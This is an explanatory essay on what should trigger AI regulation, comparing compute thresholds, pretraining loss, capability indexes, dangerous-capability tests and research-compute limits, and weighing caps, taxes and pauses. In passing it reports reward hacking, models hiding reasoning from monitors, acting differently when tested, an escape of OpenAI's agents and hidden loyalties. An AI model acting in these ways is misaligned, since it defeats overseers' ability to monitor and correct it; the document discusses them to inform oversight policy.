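The legal limit on alcohol in a driver's blood is a good model for the trigger of a conditional rule. Decades of crash records link blood alcohol to the risk of a crash, and a police officer can measure it at the roadside before anyone gets hurt. Drivers can do very little to fake the reading, and 0.08 percent indicates roughly the same danger in one driver as in another.

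A trigger for AI should pass the same four tests. It should fire when the danger is close and seldom otherwise. A developer or regulator should be able to measure it early enough to act. Companies should find it hard to change the reading without changing what it is supposed to show. And readings from different companies should be comparable, or the rule will fall hardest on whichever company measures itself most strictly. No candidate passes all four tests, and those that are easiest to measure tend to have the loosest connection to any particular harm.

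### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 has one of 10^26, ten times as many. A company can estimate the figure before training starts, because for most language models the main training run takes roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the learned numbers in the model and the tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which puts it above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Gaming the figure is fairly hard, since the chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity.

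The two laws count computing differently, though. The EU adds up the computing that goes into a model's capabilities before release, and a recital to the Act mentions pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but its definition does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on training a model and another 4 × 10^25 on generating its training text. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 by the European method, but in California the developer's lawyers could argue that it is 8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

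According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them far fewer. They included some of the most capable models in the world.

The Californian law can still apply to Anthropic, because it covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. One large training run would oblige Anthropic to publish its safety framework. But the duties to publish a report on each new model, and to report when a model deceives its developer, apply only to models above the threshold. If Kaplan counted as the statute does, those duties do not cover most of the year's Claude models. In Europe, the Act presumes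 that any model above 10^25 poses a systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so his claim about OpenAI's model is presumably based on an estimate.

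Compute thresholds go out of date because developers keep learning to do more with the same number of operations. The research group Epoch AI calls this a gain in "software efficiency". If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year (a hypothetical rate), a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. Its draft bill uses that figure, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

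McCandlish and Sacks could both be right about the same compute threshold. If it stays fixed, dangerous capabilities appear in models below it as methods improve, and ordinary companies begin to exceed it as chips get cheaper. California has told its technology department to review the definitions every year from 2027, which helps only if the legislature acts on the advice.

### Pretraining loss, and the dispute between Pachocki and Kaplan

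On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring something closer to the model's ability. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. In reinforcement learning it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen after the first stage:

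loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss "and other measurements", and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches an agreed milestone. Loss falls as a model gives the right token a higher probability. A model that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, Pachocki puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99, a typical probability of 37 percent, and GPT-4 at about 0.91, or 40 percent. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models acquired what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68.

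Loss is attractive as a trigger where experts dispute the danger, because a rule can use it without naming a harm. Falling loss has accompanied many kinds of new abilities, including ones nobody was testing for, and developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning starts. But loss isn't tied to any particular danger, so it gives no basis for choosing a threshold. Pachocki concedes that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for decades, was blunter in a comment quoted in the newsletter thezvi, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". A limit of 0.70 is therefore a guess about where unknown abilities begin, and 0.65 might be just as good.

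There may be little time to argue over what should set the rule off. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the earlier rate.

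Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's losses in return, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because reinforcement learning makes a model more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. To show this, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The last column below applies an illustrative limit of 0.89, which would stop any model whose loss fell below it. Nobody has proposed that figure.

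| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | stopped |

The limit would stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which scores 12 points higher. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. According to the newsletter thezvi, GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4 in loss, although OpenAI released it almost three years later.

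Pachocki had already listed this weakness in the original post, so the two scientists disagree more about how much it matters than about what loss fails to measure. Kaplan's remaining objections are about how companies would respond to a limit.

One problem is that companies could easily make the loss look worse. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples, such as changing how training slows down at the end, adding a second objective, or letting the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. These changes need not weaken the finished model, and customers do not pay for a low loss. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. By contrast, a company that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie.

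A company barred from improving its pretraining will rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a carelessly designed reward teaches a model to pursue a high score for its own sake. Kaplan cites automated alignment audits of four recent Claude models, in which the largest misbehaved less than the smallest, scoring 2.67 against 3.19. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that the largest was also the most aware of being tested. Improving pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors cannot read it.

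Anthropic and OpenAI use different test data and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so their reported losses can't be compared directly. Anthropic's first Claude, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's own test. A rule banning models from either company with a loss below 0.70 would have outlawed every Claude model ever made. This is perhaps the easiest problem to fix. Microsoft could report a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model that is directly comparable to OpenAI's, because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring the loss per byte of text instead of per token, and building new shared test sets. A regulator could keep such a set secret and run every company's models on it.

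Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Loss seems more useful as a warning than as a limit. If loss fell below an agreed value, the rule could require the developer to test the finished model much more thoroughly. A misleading reading would then waste some testing time but would not by itself decide whether the model goes ahead.

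### Capability indexes

An index covers the effects of reinforcement learning, but a company can calculate it only after spending most of the training budget. The index also has to keep adding harder benchmarks as models approach the highest meaningful scores on the old ones. Understanding AI recounts that on MMLU, a set of exam questions that was once the standard benchmark, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent by 2023. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93 percent would be a sign of cheating. Whoever chooses the new benchmarks influences when a rule applies.

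A model's score also depends on how it is tested. In Kaplan's comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. If the threshold were 178, this difference in setup might decide which company the rule restrains.

The score is also a poor measure of any particular danger. A model could reach 180 by being brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at hacking, or the reverse. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a limit would need an index of this sort and a decision about which kinds of intelligence count.

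A drafter could instead base the trigger on how fast the index rises, on the theory that a sudden acceleration means AI has begun to improve itself. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that an acceleration can have other causes. The rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025, so this trigger would have fired both times. Many people attribute the second acceleration to AI's help with research, as METR largely does. But nobody explained the first one that way, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough, and the usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning. If Anthropic merely adopted the same technique later, its acceleration was a one-time increase in the rate, not the start of a runaway process.

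### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A rule is tied most closely to a harm when it is triggered by a test for the ability to cause that harm. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out what makes an ability worth using as a trigger. Someone has to be able to explain how it would lead to harm, and the harm has to be very large. Karnofsky looks for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The precautions should be difficult enough to need advance preparation, since a company can apply an easy fix right away. The ability should also be one that could arrive fairly soon, and its description should be exact enough to guide the people who design the test.

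Six abilities made the list:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of such a state
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar
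- automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it

None of the tests on Karnofsky's list would detect gradual disempowerment, and only the one about persuasion comes close to covering the concentration of power. Karnofsky left out threats that nobody could describe well enough to test for. That is reasonable for a list of tests, but it means the list reflects what testers can measure more than what people fear.

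Karnofsky's remedy for tests that are too easy is the "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons advice, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A test that takes less work to run is useful if any model that fails it would also fail the limit eval. Karnofsky argues that if a model passes the limit eval, the developer should act as though the danger is real, because there is no practical way left to show that it isn't.

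Models have been outgrowing tests faster than people can build new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing results. AI systems succeeded on it about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. A regulator whose threshold was 40 hours could not have determined whether the model had crossed it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

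### What errors in the test do

Even a good test makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how common dangerous models are. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 models (5 percent) are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It flags 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so only about 30 percent of its alarms are true. Of the 865 models it clears, 10 (about 1.2 percent) are dangerous.

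A regulator can move the threshold but can't reduce both kinds of mistake that way:

| Threshold | Dangerous models caught (of 50) | Safe models flagged (of 950) | Alarms that are true | Cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 19 | 57% | 2.6% |
| Middle | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Low | 48 | 285 | 14% | 0.3% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one catches 8 more dangerous models and flags 190 more safe ones, or about 24 false alarms per extra catch. The change is worthwhile if letting a dangerous model through is more than about 24 times as bad as holding up a safe one. Almost anyone would accept the lower threshold if the danger is an epidemic and the hold-up is a month of extra testing. But if flagged models are banned indefinitely, people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about the threshold.

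They will disagree about individual alarms as well. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it flags, then

share of alarms that are true = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A sceptic who thinks that one model in 200 is dangerous will conclude that about 4 percent of the middle threshold's alarms are true, while someone who thinks that one in five is dangerous will conclude that 67 percent are, even if both accept everything the testers report about the test's accuracy. This makes it less likely that a measurement can settle disagreements between people with different expectations. A rule can still bind them both, but only if it states in advance that an alarm triggers the consequence, however likely anyone thinks the alarm is to be right.

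In reality nobody knows *s* or *f* either. To find out how many dangerous models a test catches, testers need models they already know are dangerous. They can make some by deliberately training a flaw into a model, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which would lead testers to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

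### AI's share of AI research

Pachocki and Kaplan both want to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and a trigger based on how much of the research AI already does would be closely tied to that danger. It's surprisingly difficult to set a threshold for it. Suppose that AI does a share *a* of the work in no time at all, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of

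1 / (1 − *a*)

If AI does 50 percent of the research work, the work goes twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 95 percent twenty times. An auditor who puts the share at 50 percent when it is really 55 will underestimate the speed-up by about a tenth, but one who puts it at 90 percent when it is really 95 will underestimate it by half. Real research is messier, since experiments have to wait for chips and AI takes time to do its part, but a small error still matters most when the share is high, which is also when the danger is greatest.

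A company and a regulator would first have to agree on what to count, since AI might write 95 percent of a company's code while people choose every experiment. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could pay staff to approve each of the AI's decisions with a click and record the work as human. Outsiders have little to check those records against. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. It has since published three measures of the pace of frontier development, according to El Colombiano's *Anthropic revela cómo mide el riesgo de que su IA se desarrolle*, but a regulator could not use them to compare companies unless the others adopted them too.

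Research compute may be easier to audit. A trigger based on a company's total research compute would also catch a developer that trains many efficient models, each below 10^26 operations. But research is hard to separate from everything else that runs on the same chips. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition of capabilities activities such that limiting them would slow AI progress, companies could not escape the limit by relabelling their work, and experts would mostly agree on how to classify a given job. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds AI up. Counting all of a company's compute would be simpler, but it would give companies no reason to move compute into safety research.

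Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, including the user, model and hours, for auditors to inspect. They think a company determined to cheat could get around basic logs, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If they are right, research compute is the best of the measures of general progress, though it would still not show what the research had produced.

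### Company size, incidents and unemployment

Company size is easy to measure, since large companies already publish audited accounts. A company can try to split itself up to avoid the rule, so SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold. But revenue is only loosely related to danger. A retailer with huge sales and a modest chatbot is much less of a concern than a laboratory that has no sales and spends billions of its investors' dollars on chips. California therefore uses revenue only to identify which developers already above the compute threshold can afford heavier duties.

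Banking law shows what can happen when a rule's trigger depends more on size. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which American banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, collapsed the following March.

Incidents are about as closely tied to the danger as a trigger can be, because something has already gone wrong. They are no use against a harm that arrives all at once, but a near miss, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, gives a warning while the harm is still tolerable. The weakness is that the company usually knows first. If disclosing that escape had automatically halted OpenAI's research, its lawyers would have had a strong reason to describe it more mildly. American aviation avoids this problem by separating reports from punishment. Pilots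 who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. An incident trigger links the two, which discourages reporting unless the restriction falls on the whole industry or the penalty for concealment is much worse than the halt.

Calero includes mass unemployment among the conditions for a slowdown. Statistical offices publish the unemployment rate every month, and no AI company can fake it. Economists have experience with such triggers. In 2019 Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government automatically send people money once the three-month average unemployment rate had risen half a percentage point above its low for the previous year. The July 2024 figures met this condition, but no recession followed. Sahm had doubted the signal because part of the rise came from more people looking for work.

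An AI rule would have the same trouble, and the further problem of deciding whether AI was the cause. Unemployment also rises late, after employers have reorganised around the new systems, and the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

### Could any trigger track disempowerment or concentrated power?

The obvious triggers for a rule on gradual disempowerment are statistics on how much the economy and the state still depend on people. A government could track the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of its revenue that comes from taxes on wages, or the share of official decisions that no person reviews. Companies would find the first two hard to manipulate, but neither tracks the harm closely. Workers' share of American income fell by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, well before language models could have caused the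 decline. Norway's government gets a large part of its revenue from oil and gas, but voters still replace it through elections.

Timing is a worse problem. Measures of disempowerment become alarming only as voters and officials lose the influence they would need to enforce the rule, whereas a warning about a weapon can come while the people who would respond still have the power to act. The threshold therefore has to be low, which means many false alarms, and Cowen and Kulveit would disagree about which alarms were false. A drafter could probably defend only a mild consequence, such as a public inquiry when several of these statistics fall together for some years. A stronger response would have to be tied to a measure of general AI progress, on the assumption that more capable systems speed up disempowerment.

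Concentration of power is somewhat easier to measure. Competition law already uses size as a sign of power that others cannot check. The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", which has special duties, if it passes set levels of turnover or market value and has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for a service such as a search engine. A similar rule for AI could be based on a company's share of the world's computing power.

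The rule could also be set off by a wide gap between the best model a company keeps to itself and the best one that anyone else can use, since a small group with a model far ahead of its rivals' could use it to stage a coup. Kaplan's figures make it possible to measure this gap for the first time. Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 in November, about 7 points above Claude Fable 5.2, its best public one. But holding a model back for three months of safety testing also widens the gap, so a rule that penalised the gap would push a careful developer to release the model sooner. Giving outside inspectors access to the unreleased model would avoid this, because the company could then keep testing it without keeping it secret.

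Neither measure would reveal a hidden loyalty, which an auditor has to look for in the model itself. The measures would also do little against a government that builds its own systems, because a president planning to misuse a secret military model would be very unlikely to publish its score.

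## Choosing what the rule does once it applies

A driver who exceeds the alcohol limit may get a fine, lose their licence or go to prison, depending on the country. Triggering an AI rule can likewise have very different consequences, which slow different parts of a developer's work.

A developer runs many experiments to find better methods, then uses those methods in one large training run. Its staff use the finished model, increasingly for research on the next one, and the company sells access to customers. The main options restrict these stages as follows.

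| Consequence | What it restricts | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | how a company may use or release a finished model | slight, unless nobody can build the safeguards |
| Waiting period | the use of a new model in research | larger the more the new model helps |
| Cap on training compute | the size of single training runs | ends growth from larger runs but not from better methods |
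| Cap or rising tax on research compute | experiments as well as training | gradual but lasting |
| Tax on deployment | use by customers | slight and indirect |
| Halt | whatever activity the rule names | complete while it lasts, with some catching up afterwards |

A company that must add safeguards before releasing a model can often keep using it in the meantime. Anthropic has suspended the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse (Parekh 2026, *AI*), but its researchers may still use those models to build better ones after a short wait. Required safeguards can therefore protect the public without slowing progress much.

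A delay that lasts for years creates its own danger. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that societies adapt best when improvements arrive gradually. If regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and the eventual release would come as a shock. A drafter who fears home-made weapons might accept those risks, but one who fears coups probably would not.

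### Why a cap on training does not hold capability still

A cap on training compute takes effect at once for any company about to exceed it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, and a fixed cap would end that growth for the largest runs. But software would keep getting more efficient, which makes compute thresholds go out of date.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated these gains at about sixfold a year. They checked the estimate by looking for later models that had matched an earlier one with less compute. For a capability that takes 10^26 operations today,

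operations needed after *t* years = 10^26 / 6^*t*

which comes to about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. By then, a developer who stayed just under a cap of 10^26 could build a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations with today's methods. A fixed cap therefore restrains capability less each year, and to hold capability steady the government would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its level every year.

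The cap would still slow progress considerably. If runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, together they give a thirtyfold yearly increase, or nearly five doublings. Without larger runs, efficiency alone would give about two and a half doublings a year.

Writing the yearly cut into law would require agreement on the rate, but estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Suppose a legislature assumed sixfold. After two years, its cap would be four times too strict if the true rate were threefold, and a hundred times too loose if it were sixtyfold. *The Closing Window* also warns that dangerous training could eventually move to small clusters of chips that nobody monitors. If one consumer chip were enough for such training, limits on compute would probably become unenforceable.

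### Critical windows and the overhang

Time to prepare is most useful within a certain range of AI capability, which Calero calls a critical window. For misalignment, the window may come when models are close enough to dangerous ones to be useful for experiments, and capable enough to help with the research. For unemployment, it may come when the first workers lose their jobs to AI, because voters and politicians would then see the need for measures such as unemployment compensation.

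A short pause before the critical window opens gains little. In an invented example, a capability index stands at 80 and rises one point a month, and the critical window runs from 100 to 110.

| Policy | Enters window | Leaves window | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | month 20 | month 30 | 10 months |
| Six-month pause now, normal speed afterwards | month 26 | month 36 | 10 months |
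| Six-month pause now, faster progress afterwards | month 22 | month 31 | 9 months |
| Half speed inside the window | month 20 | month 40 | 20 months |

Under the third policy, the index is assumed to rise by 1.25 points a month for 20 months after the pause, which recovers five of the six lost points. This policy leaves people with less useful time than no pause.

Calero expects faster progress after a pause because of an overhang. While a rule forbids large training runs, engineers still design better chips, builders finish data centres and researchers improve their methods. When the rule ends, a company can afford a much larger run and gets more out of every operation. It may also spend more, because the expected reward has grown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) illustrates the scale with a model in which compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory starting a year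 late can repeat the leader's research with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

An overhang also makes a restriction harder to enforce. As chips and methods improve, more companies and countries can afford to break the limit, and each would gain more by doing so. The government can then ease the limit, or it can try to restrain chip factories and academic research as well, which would be extremely costly.

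Calero therefore prefers a long slowdown to a short pause. The slowdown would begin before the window and continue through it. Continued progress would relieve some of the pressure. The overhang may also grow more slowly in a slowdown that lasts for years, because weaker demand for chips would give manufacturers less reason to improve them and less practice at doing so. Calero isn't confident about this, because it depends on how the chip industry would respond.

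In the invented example, a six-month pause inside the window would also help, because people would then have 16 months there. But nobody knows where the window starts, and people may not recognise it even when they are in it. Experts who disagree about what the danger is will look for it in different places. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment may think the window is already open, while Cowen might doubt that there is one. Staying in the window longer is also risky because it gives thieves more time to steal a nearly dangerous model.

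Calero still allows for a full halt in some conditions. If harm would arrive very suddenly, without reliable warning signs, a gradual slowdown might only delay it. A halt may also be right if preparation would take too long while AI keeps improving, or if researchers could prepare nearly as well with today's models as with later ones.

### Calero's limits on research

Final training runs use only about a tenth of a company's research compute, according to Calero, though the figure comes mainly from one laboratory in one year. A cap on those runs alone would leave the rest available for finding better methods. Calero's proposal restricts all of the company's research compute, in three layers.

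The first is a hard cap on the research compute that each company may use in a year, with a progressive tax on use below the cap. The tax starts at a level high enough to spare small companies. Suppose the cap is 100 units, and the tax adds 10 percent to the price of units 41 to 60, 50 percent to units 61 to 80, and 200 percent to units 81 to 100. A company using 30 units pays no tax. A company using 90 pays tax equal to the normal price of 32 units, which raises its computing bill by about a third, and its next unit costs three times the normal price.

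The last layer is a cap on any single training run. Without it, a company that normally used 10 of its 100 units on the final run could use all 100 and build a far larger model than before. The cap also takes effect immediately, whereas a limit on experiments takes time to reduce the supply of new methods.

Limits on research would lower the sixfold rate itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency improvements help only at large scale, and that developers need large scale to discover them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme version of this idea, in which better methods help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops rising too. Discussing training caps, Calero similarly concedes that the methods that taught models to reason would not have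 worked on a model as small as GPT-2.

How far the rate would fall is uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the formula

pace = productivity × (research compute)^ε

where productivity depends on how capable the best current model is, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. The paper sets ε at one half, so a company needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Conversely, cutting research compute to a quarter would halve the pace. If gains in efficiency followed the same rule, the sixfold yearly gain would fall to about 2.4-fold. What takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 1.7 × 10^25 after two years, instead of 2.8 × 10^24.

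This estimate depends heavily on setting ε to one half. If ε were 0.2, the same cut would slow research by only about 24 percent, and if it were 0.9, by about 71 percent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute for experiments is the only input that limits progress in methods, but acknowledges that this would not hold if AI systems could rapidly improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. Limits on research compute might therefore work least well if AI improves itself rapidly, which is the main fear of many people who support them.

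They are also harder to enforce than a training cap. Calero concedes that a dishonest company could record experiments as customer use, or split itself into several companies, each with its own allowance. A regulator could roughly check a company's research by subtracting customer use from the total capacity of its chips, but the company might falsify that figure too. One large training run is harder to disguise, which is another reason for the third layer.

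Even an honest company would have trouble deciding what to count. Using its own model to prepare its accounts probably isn't AI research, but using it to write training text for the next model probably is. Calero would count any computing the company controls whose results help its research. Applied literally, this could cover ordinary customer conversations that the company later uses for training.

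A cap on each company may also fail to limit progress across the field, because researchers publish their work and companies learn from one another. The cap would hold back the leaders while their followers caught up, which could make some risks worse. For example, more companies would be able to build a model that can help make weapons, although a single company would be less likely to gain unchecked power. A cap on the whole field would prevent this, but somebody would have to divide the allowance among rival companies.

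Calero would also let a company use more research compute if a regulator approves its safety case for faster progress. This would reward safety research but bring back the dispute over what counts as safe enough, which a general slowdown was supposed to avoid.

### A tax on deployment

To address mass unemployment, Calero suggests a different tax, on customers' use of AI. Workers lose their jobs when employers adopt AI, and a cap on research would do little to slow adoption of existing models.

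A flat tax on every token would apply the same rate to a modest program that helps a nurse write notes and to a system that replaces a whole office of workers. Calero would make the rate rise with the model's capability, on the assumption that more powerful systems replace workers and weaker ones mostly assist them. If the economic data showed that replacement depended on how heavily firms used AI rather than on which models they used, a flat tax would be better. If the data showed no replacement, the tax would be unnecessary.

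The deployment tax has two serious weaknesses. There is no simple way to rank models by capability for tax purposes, since the amount of computing used for each answer is a poor guide. Companies can also avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own machines. If a job costs $6 on a hosted model and $10 on the company's own machines, a tax above $4 will drive the customer away and raise no money. Calero considers the tax a more tentative proposal than the limits on research.

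It would slow AI research only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for it. A moratorium on new data centres would slow research more, but it would also hold back useful systems that pose little danger, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### Weitzman's formula for choosing between a cap and a tax

The economist Martin Weitzman asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) whether a government that is unsure of an industry's costs should set a price or a quantity. For AI, the quantity is the amount of research compute that companies give up, the price is a tax on each unit they use, and the cost is whatever the companies lose by giving it up. Weitzman's formula is

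Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / (2(C″)²)

The symbols mean the following:

- Δ (delta) is how much better off society can expect to be under the tax than under the cap. If it is negative, the cap is better.
- σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of the industry's marginal cost, the cost of giving up one more unit. It measures how far the government's estimate is likely to be off.
- C″ is how much the marginal cost rises with each further unit given up.
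- B″ is how much the marginal benefit, the harm that one more unit given up would prevent, changes with each further unit. It is normally negative, because the first cuts prevent the most harm.

Suppose the marginal cost rises by $2 billion with every unit, and the government's estimate of it is equally likely to be $2 billion too high or too low, so σ² is 4. Under a tax, companies would give up one unit more or less than the government planned. If the marginal benefit falls by $1 billion per unit, B″ is −1 and Δ is 4 × (−1 + 2) / 8, or $0.5 billion in favour of the tax. If it falls by $6 billion per unit, Δ is −$2 billion and the cap is better.

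A tax lets companies cut their compute by less when cutting it turns out to be expensive. The savings outweigh the added harm as long as each extra unit of compute does only a little more harm than the last. If harm climbs steeply, one unexpected unit can do more damage than the flexibility saves. A cap therefore does better when marginal harm rises more steeply than marginal cost. This supports Calero's choice of caps for catastrophes and taxes for job losses.

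The formula assumes that both marginal curves are roughly straight near the best level of restraint and that the government knows their slopes. It also assumes that the government must choose the cap or tax before it learns the true costs, and cannot revise its choice later. Every unit of compute must do the same harm, whoever uses it, and the cap must leave the compute with the companies that value it most. In climate policy, companies can achieve this by trading permits, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. But Calero points out that a computing operation used for frontier research is much more dangerous than one used in a small startup, so free trading could move compute to the most dangerous users.

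The basic formula also assumes that surprises about harm are unrelated to surprises about cost, but for AI research they may well be linked. If models suddenly became good at improving their successors, companies would want research compute much more just as using it became more dangerous. Under a tax, companies would then use more of it. Weitzman's analysis favours caps more strongly when costs and benefits rise together.

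Deep uncertainty is a more basic problem for the formula, because experts dispute B″ itself. Someone who expects gradual harm will give it a small value, while someone who expects a sudden takeover will assume a threshold at which one more unit of compute brings disaster.

The usual argument that a cliff calls for a cap works only if the government knows roughly where the cliff is. Suppose that a $10 trillion catastrophe will happen once research compute passes some level, and that this level is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 units. Each additional unit in that range then adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, or $100 billion of expected harm. Because each unit adds the same expected harm, B″ is zero and the formula favours a tax.

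Calero's partial answer is to limit how fast capability grows, so that tests can detect a dangerous ability soon after it appears. This is an argument for moving slowly enough to learn. Weitzman's formula leaves out the benefit of learning because the government in it chooses only once.

### Amodei's five principles and the waiting period

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier:

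- Companies must assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private organisations with a government licence, must test and audit the models. The government may block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators must work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
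- A company must wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.
- An agency must set capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and may block models that reach a threshold without meeting them.

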